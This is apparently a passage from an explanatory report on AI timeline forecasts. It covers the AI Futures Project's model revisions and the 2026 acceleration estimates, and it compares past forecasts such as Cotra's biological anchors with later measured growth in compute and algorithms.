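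The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is only weak support for those dates, because all three thresholds go into the same model with the same projections of compute and staff, and the same people chose the settings. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, still differed greatly:

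| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August version also corrected a double-counting error. The AI Futures Project had assumed that AI was not yet speeding up progress. The model therefore underestimated how fast effective compute was already growing, and so overestimated how much capability each increase in effective compute brings. It then applied that relationship to a simulation in which AI did speed up progress. This counted AI's help twice and made the forecast dates too early.

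Another change slowed the acceleration after automation. The forecasting model now simulates training runs, so a better algorithm has no effect on the leading AI model until the developer has trained a new one with it. One remaining simplification is that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of index points, whether it comes from chips or algorithms. This would be inaccurate if important algorithms are scale-dependent. Halstead also noted that nobody had updated the projections of compute and other inputs since December 2025. He now expected more investment in AI infrastructure than they assumed.

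### The surprise of November 2026

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the doubling. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which matches METR's estimates, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

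All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' simple extrapolations of recent trends give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

They also kept the August model and discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7x acceleration. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026, the date moved later, because the acceleration had to have grown more slowly to match both figures.

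The February date deserves little weight. Even with the most aggressive settings, the filter keeps fewer than one simulation in 25. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, those simulations may match November's figure for the wrong reason and go wrong afterwards. The filter also relies on METR's uncertain estimates. Tadepalli's split between AI and experiment compute would reduce AI's part of a doubling to about 1.4x.

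Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the model's settings and structure, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One possible source is their outdated compute projections. If Anthropic gave its researchers much more experiment compute in 2026, as Tadepalli argues, the model's projections would have left out the increase, and the model was less wrong about AI labour than it appears. If experiment compute stayed on trend, the model greatly underestimated how much AI helps researchers.

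### Which input past forecasts misjudged

The biological anchors forecast has the most useful record because Cotra published each input separately. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs and Davidson's with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Their projections of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve about 1.3x a year, but they improved 3x.

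These numbers imply that Cotra and Davidson expected compute itself to grow about 2.8x a year, while it actually grew 3.6x. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 77% of the error and compute for the rest. The effect on dates is large, because raising effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at a constant 3.6x a year, but just under 12 years at 10.7x.

Cotra had said she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She started from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the required compute halved every 16 months, and chose a slower rate for two reasons. Researchers could optimise directly for a benchmark but not for transformative AI, which nobody had built. Transformative AI might also require progress on several separate problems. Both reasons were sensible, but the slower rate was further from later measurements. Using the 16-month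 figure would have removed only about a third of the error in her algorithmic rate.

When an analyst later updated Davidson's model, its date for full automation moved from about 2040 to about 2030. The faster growth rates explain only part of that shift, because the analyst also assumed that existing models could already automate more research.

More recent forecasters often misjudged which trend to extend. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and those of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions), and found that most had underestimated progress. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September. He thinks much of his error came from placing his forecasts halfway between the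 long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Cotra made a similar choice in January 2026, when she raised her forecast for the longest time horizon from just under 20 hours to only 24.

Forecasts can also be too fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions and found that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. The result depends heavily on the measure. According to METR's figure, the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario by November, but Naam found that the scenario's time horizons at 80% success were more than 100 times longer than those OpenAI and Google reported for their own research.

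No one has been able to check the predicted dates, because the milestones have not arrived. Cotra's median looks too late mainly because current forecasts are earlier, and those could also be wrong. The same applies to much older predictions that the AI Futures Project considers impressive. Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would match human intelligence by 2029, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, has given 2028 as his median since 2001. Hans Moravec first predicted 2010, then changed his date to 2040.

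This record gives evidence about growth rates but almost none about which combining rule is right, since compute grew quickly throughout. The choice of rule matters when forecasters correct their past errors. Suppose a forecaster raises their estimate of algorithmic progress from 3x to 10x a year and keeps the independent rule. If compute growth then falls from 4x to 2x a year, the corrected forecast has effective compute growing at 81% of its rate before the slowdown, compared with 72% in the original forecast. Under the proportional rule, the figure is 50% with either estimate. The correction would improve the forecast while compute keeps growing quickly, but it could make the forecast worse at predicting a slowdown.
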